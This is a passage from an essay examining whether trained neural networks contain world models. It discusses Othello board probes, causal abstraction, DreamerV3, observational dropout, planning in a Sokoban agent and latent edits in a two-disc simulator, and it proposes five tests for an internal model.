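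Liu and colleagues gave their networks continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. A network that received a long history of positions then fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did. Under Newton's laws, the next position depends on only the last two, and when they restricted a network to the recent past, it developed internal states corresponding to gravitational forces. A network without Newton's law may therefore still have a model, because an ellipse is also a model of an orbit, although it can't be used to predict what would happen if the sun's mass changed.

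### When the mapping does the work

Editing one square tests one variable. *Causal abstraction* applies the same idea to a whole algorithm. A researcher proposes an algorithm and specifies which part of the network's state holds each intermediate result. Suppose a network receives four letters, in two pairs, and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm computes whether the first two letters match (P), then whether the last two match (Q), and finally whether P and Q are the same.

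For the letters AABC, P is true and Q is false. For DEFF, P is false and Q is true. The answer in both cases is "no". The researcher copies the part that supposedly holds P from the second run into the first. P and Q are now both false, so the algorithm's answer is "yes". If the network's answer also changes to "yes", and the network matches the algorithm on many other swaps, it counts as implementing the algorithm.

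The result depends on which mappings the researcher may use. In 2025 Sutter and colleagues showed that with unrestricted mappings, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm. For example, a network may have only copied the four letters by its halfway point and use its later layers to look up the answer in a table. A complicated mapping can still compare the first two letters and report the result as P, even though the network has not compared them. To make P false, the mapping replaces the second letter with a different one. Every swap then gives the predicted answer, because the mapping makes the comparison that the network was supposed to make.

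Structural correspondences are easy to find for the same reason, as in the case of the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade. Shea therefore counted only relations that the rest of the system is sensitive to. Allowing only linear mappings is a similar restriction, because each layer of a network starts by computing weighted sums and so can easily use whatever a linear probe can read. But allowing only linear mappings may exclude real representations, because networks also compute nonlinear functions.

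The Othello edits avoid most of this problem. Li and colleagues used a nonlinear probe, but they trained it to read boards, not to make the edits succeed. Nanda and colleagues' edits were linear. The edits to impossible boards are especially helpful. If the network stored only the list of moves, an edit could work by replacing that list with one that leads to the edited board. But no legal list leads to an impossible board, and the edits to impossible boards left the fewest errors.

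### Representation and understanding in networks

Yetman proposes that an internal state represents a feature of the world if it meets four conditions: (1) the state carries information about the feature, (2) the system can exploit that information, (3) exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and (4) the state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour. Probes can test the first two conditions, and interventions can test the other two.

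Behaviour alone can't show whether a system uses a model. Yetman imagines a driver who reaches her children's school by a route she has never taken before. She may have used a map, tried every road, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to work in that town. Yetman argues that, for the Othello network, the probes and edits together show that it represents the board.

This seems right, but controller A's switch also meets the four conditions. It carries information about the room, the heater uses that information, and the switch helps keep the temperature within a few degrees of the target in varied weather. Yetman counts feature detectors as standard examples of representations, so this is not an objection to the account. But it means that meeting the conditions doesn't settle whether the board is a model in any stronger sense.

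Yetman also doesn't require that a representation be capable of being wrong. Other philosophers do, because false representations explain failures. Yetman replies that someone who always reads an accurate map upside down will fail just as reliably. The disagreement hardly matters for the network's internal board state, because editing it makes it wrong about the game, and the network then makes the mistakes that this error would predict.

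*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) sets a stricter standard for understanding than Yetman does. It holds that a system understands a property of its target if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, has a stable connection to the target and supports reliable predictions. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. A regularity is real if a description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts better than chance, so a system that only memorises understands nothing.

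Freeborn thinks networks often reach this standard, but that their understanding is usually *fractured*. It consists of many pieces that each work locally, rather than a few general principles, and its internal variables often don't correspond to the natural variables of the target. The shortest-path network and the planet network, with its five laws, both fit this description. Even the Othello network may be more fragmented than its edits suggest. Vafa and colleagues (2025) cite an analysis that found a "bag of heuristics" inside a GPT trained on the game. In Grush's terms, such a network would be closer to a lookup table than to an articulated model, although much more compact than a list of games.

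### What kind of structure the board state has

The network's internal board state covaries with the actual board, and the network uses it to predict moves. Whether it is a structural representation depends on which relations matter. A move is legal only if discs lie in the right order along a line, and editing one square in the internal state correctly changed which moves the network predicted to be legal elsewhere. The later layers must therefore treat the squares according to their positions on the board.

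But the match in layout could be in the connections of those layers instead of in the board state. Li and colleagues found that the directions their probes used for neighbouring squares formed a rough grid, clearer than in an untrained network. They did not test whether the predictions depend on that grid. Testing this would mean scrambling the grid while keeping each square readable, as with Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's scrambled thermostat. If the moves stayed legal, the board state would be more like 64 detectors whose outputs the later layers have learned to combine.

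The experiments also leave Grush's question open. The network had the full list of moves in all of them, so they do not show whether its board state could stand in for the game without that list, or whether the network can step that state forward to future positions.

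## Do trained networks run their models forward?

The Othello network's board state represents the game at one moment, whereas an emulator in Grush's sense can keep running without input from the world, as C's equation does when someone unplugs the thermometer. Some trained networks can do this because their designers gave them a separate part for prediction. It is harder to show that networks trained only to collect rewards can do it.

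### Networks with a built-in dynamics model

The clearest case is DreamerV3, a learning system for games and simulated robots (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023; journal version 2025). It has three networks: an *actor* that chooses actions, a *critic* that estimates how much reward will follow, and a world model that predicts what each action will lead to.

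The world model's state consists of a memory, h, and a summary of the current image, z. At each step, the model updates the memory using its previous state and the last action, a:

h(t) = f(h(t-1), z(t-1), a(t-1))

The function f therefore receives an efference copy. A predictor estimates z from h alone, while an encoder computes z from h and the actual image. Training brings the two estimates of z closer together and requires the state to hold enough information to reconstruct the image. The system uses the encoder's z when there is an image. Otherwise it keeps running on the predicted z, like a Kalman filter with a gain of zero.

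In one demonstration, the world model received five images of a maze and a list of the actions that followed, and predicted the next 45 frames without seeing any of them. The actor learns only from short sequences simulated in this way. The same actor then acts on states that the encoder computes from real images, so simulated states can replace real ones without any change to the controller, as Grush's theory requires. DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks and was the first system to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a staged curriculum. While playing, though, the actor chooses each action without first simulating alternatives. DreamerV3 runs its model offline during training, whereas Mel's robot Murphy did so before each reach.

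Hafner and colleagues built DreamerV3's world model as a separate network and trained it to predict, so its presence there is not a discovery. The separation does allow the model to be reused. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) let DreamerV3 agents explore without a task, for rewards such as novelty, and then used their world models to train actors for particular tasks. On 25 simulated movement tasks, several kinds of exploration produced actors that matched those trained on the tasks directly. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, the best reached only 51 per cent of that level. In another experiment, Keller and colleagues kept the world model but replaced the actor, the critic and the part that predicts reward. Because the model can be used with a new controller in this way, it is more than a step in the old controller's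 calculations.

### Prediction as a by-product

Evolution produced predictive brains without comparing their predictions with the right answers. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, asked whether prediction could also arise in a network simply because an agent needed it. At each step, their agent received a real observation with a fixed probability and otherwise received the output of a second network. That network's inputs were the agent's action and the previous observation, whether real or generated. They trained both networks only to increase reward, and never trained the second to match the missing observation. They called the method *observational dropout*.

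In one task, the agent had to swing up a pole hanging from a cart and balance it. It succeeded most of the time when it saw one frame in ten, and about half the time when it saw one in twenty. Freeman and colleagues then trained new controllers entirely inside the second network and transferred them to the real task. This worked best when the original agent had seen only about 3 to 5 per cent of frames, but even then the new controllers could balance the real pole only briefly. When the original agent had seen many more frames, it had not needed the second network, so the second network never learned to predict.

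The second network learned only what the task required. In a grid world where the agent collected apples and avoided fires, a typical network predicted the next view after the agent moved down or right, but not after it moved up or left. In a racing game, the agent could still drive with 70 per cent of the frames missing. The second network sometimes predicted a bend that wasn't there, until a real frame corrected the prediction.

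The researchers had built a separate network with the inputs and outputs of a forward model, so only the predictive content emerged from training. This design did not guarantee that the network would become a forward model. In the grid world, the controller played almost as well with a larger network that had fewer built-in assumptions about space, but that network's outputs had no interpretable relation to the next view. Freeman and colleagues compare these outputs to the internal memory of a recurrent network, which a controller can use even if it does not resemble an observation.

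They also show that a controller designed with a badly wrong model can balance a pole that is already upright. Suppose an uncorrected tilt grows by a fifth at each step, but doubles in the model. The controller subtracts twice the current tilt to cancel the predicted one. A tilt of 1 degree becomes 1.2 - 2 = -0.8 degrees, then 0.64, and so on towards zero. Yet the model predicts that an uncorrected tilt of 1 degree will reach 32 degrees after five steps, when it would really reach about 2.5. Successful control with a model is therefore weak evidence that the model predicts well, unless wrong predictions would hurt performance on the task.

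### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model. Its internal state has the same 8-by-8 layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. The network updates this state three times before every move.

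Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The probes did much better with the network's state than with the raw board, and their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, these plans became more accurate over the 15 extra updates.

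To find out whether the network used the plans, they designed levels with a short route and a long one. Normally the agent took the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits with random patterns of similar size:

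| Layer edited | Agent walks the long route | With random patterns | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plan clearly guides the agent, but the experiment does not show that the network can carry an altered plan forward by itself, because the researchers repeated the "never" edit at every step. A plan is also closer to a series of commands than to a prediction of what the commands will do.

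Better evidence of prediction comes from the weights of a similar network. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that 59 of the network's 96 *channels*, each a grid with one number per square, stored planned routes. A high number in a "right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square. When the researchers erased what the 59 channels carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

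Certain weights connect each square in a "right" channel to the next square on the right. These weights extend a route forward from a box, while others extend it backward from a target until the two halves meet. The weights thus encode that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. Walls contribute negative numbers, which stop the route and can spread back along it, so that another route replaces it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned *transition model*, which represents how actions change the state. When they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

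### One edit, and then no help

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether a network could carry a single edit forward. The network predicts the motion of two discs that bounce off each other and the walls of a square arena, and it stores its state as 192 numbers. Liu and Chen call it a world model, a looser use of the term, since their tests involved no actions.

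The edit was meant to make the network continue as if one disc had suddenly changed velocity. Comparing 1,024 pairs of internal states, with and without such a change, revealed the main directions in which the states differed. Edits along four of these directions were enough, but edits along one or two were not. A simple formula fitted to the pairs gave the edit for the discs' current motion and the desired change in velocity. After a single edit, the network ran for 12 steps without any observations.

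Liu and Chen repeated the procedure on three newly trained networks. When no collision occurred, the predicted motion met their criteria in 87, 100 and 71 per cent of cases. When the original motion included a collision, the figures were 91, 92 and 97 per cent. Two of the three networks passed overall, and the third fell short only in the cases without collisions. Random edits of the same size failed in all three networks, as did edits meant for the other disc or for another time. The collision cases are the most interesting evidence. Changing one disc's velocity can alter when the discs meet and where the other disc goes afterwards, but the formula specified only the first disc's new velocity, so the network had to compute the rest.

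Edits to a disc's position failed. The edited runs met the accuracy criterion, but so did runs with a random edit or no edit. The shifts were at most 0.2 in an arena about 9.5 across, probably too small for that criterion to detect. It remains unclear whether a better edit could change the position.

Whether an experimenter can find a correction and whether the network can continue from the corrected state are separate questions. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined both in three larger world models that take actions: DreamerV3, an image generator called DIAMOND and a transformer called STORM. They let each model predict several steps on its own, then replaced part of its internal activity with what it would have computed from the real image. The model then ran for eight more steps, with the same actions as an unedited copy.

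The replacement improved later predictions in all nine combinations of model and task, though in five the benefit shrank over time. In one STORM run, the accuracy of the predicted terrain rose from 72 to 96 per cent at the edited step. Eight steps later it was 70 per cent, compared with 61 per cent in the unedited copy. Ten methods that estimated the correction without the real image did much worse. One of them, Liu and Chen's, improved later predictions by at most about one percentage point. Since the models could use a correct replacement, these failures reflect the editing methods more than the models.

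### Five tests for a component

Together with the work on Othello, these experiments suggest five tests of whether something inside a network is a model:

1. It covaries with a variable of the plant.
2. The network uses it, so that editing it changes the network's output as a change in the plant should.
3. It responds to commands as the plant does. From the same state, different commands lead to the states they would produce in the plant.
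4. It runs without input, staying accurate for some time after its observations stop.
5. Its parts interact as the plant's variables do.

Passing one test does not guarantee passing the earlier ones. A plant's internal clock runs for days without light, but it takes no commands. The table of 4,221 temperature predictions would pass the first four tests and fail the fifth. The Othello network has passed the first two, and the others have these results:

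| System | Covaries | Is used | Responds to commands | Runs without input | Parts interact correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | not shown |
| second network in the pole task | yes | yes | roughly | roughly | not shown |
| Sokoban network | yes | yes | partly | not shown | partly |
| two-disc network | yes | yes, in its predictions | not tested | yes | partly |

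The actor's success is part of the evidence that DreamerV3 passes the third test. The balancing example shows that a controller can succeed at some tasks with a bad model, but an actor that had learned the wrong consequences of its actions would be unlikely to succeed at so many different tasks.

The Sokoban network passes the third test only in part. Its weights encode where each push leads, but nobody has shown how to enter an arbitrary push and read off the resulting board. The fourth test is unresolved because the agent could see the board throughout its extra updates. The network does well on the fifth test for a system that nobody designed to contain a model, since the weights between squares reflect which squares are neighbours and walls block routes as they should.

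The two-disc network has a separate group of numbers for each disc, and the groups exchange signals. The researchers built in this structure, which looks like an articulated model, but the network has no separate group for a disc's velocity alone.

Having a separate model is different from having one whose parts correspond to the plant's variables. DreamerV3's world model is easy to detach and run, but these experiments do not show whether its parts correspond to those variables. The Sokoban network has recognisable parts, but no one has detached any of its components and run it as a forward model.

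### Models without a part of their own

A forward model may not have to occupy a fixed part of a network. In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) followed the velocity edits through the two-disc network. After one step, 1 to 14 per cent of the edit's effect, measured by squared length, still lay along the original four directions. They then calculated how the network's own updates would move those directions. The moved directions contained 87 to 97 per cent of the effect after one step, and 88 to 98 per cent after twelve.

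Chen and Liu found similar behaviour in an LSTM, another type of recurrent network, which had no separate groups for the two discs. This test was easier because they took the initial edit from the state the network would have had after the change. In both networks, the effect of an edit stayed compact while moving through the whole state, so a researcher who looked only where it began would have lost it after one step. The results do not show that a few numbers alone could predict the discs' motion, because the rest of the state helps determine where the effect goes next.

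The larger world models also differ in which part carries the lasting effect of an edit. In DreamerV3, Yao and colleagues edited the prediction of z, but the memory h carried the lasting effect. Restoring h to its unedited value a step later removed the effect, whereas restoring z left most of it in place. In STORM, restoring either the current state or the stored history removed much, but not all, of the effect.

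A network might even use the same parts to predict and to act. Zhu points out that a policy, a forward model and an inverse model are used to answer different questions about the same sequences of observations and actions. A network trained on such sequences could serve as all three. It would act as a forward model when given a state and a command, even though no part of it was only a forward model.

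Such a network could satisfy Grush's definition, which concerns the emulator's inputs and outputs, not its location. An investigator would have to be able to cut off the network's observations, supply commands and read the results, which requires separating its signals but not its parts. This test could become too easy, because the theorem about general agents lets an investigator calculate the consequences of actions from an agent's choices even if nothing in the agent predicts them. The procedure for entering commands and reading results must therefore leave the prediction to the network. Liu and Chen's formula did this by specifying a new velocity and leaving the network to predict the collisions.

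Mixing prediction with choice has a drawback, however. DreamerV3's world model can predict the outcome of an action its actor would never choose, which is useful when the goal changes. In the Sokoban network, the numbers that represent a route also determine how strongly the network favors it, and the stronger of two competing routes suppresses the other. An investigator may then be unable to find out what the network would predict for a push it has rejected. But when Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights through which two routes competed, both routes stayed active, so at least in that case they could remove the choice and keep the predictions.
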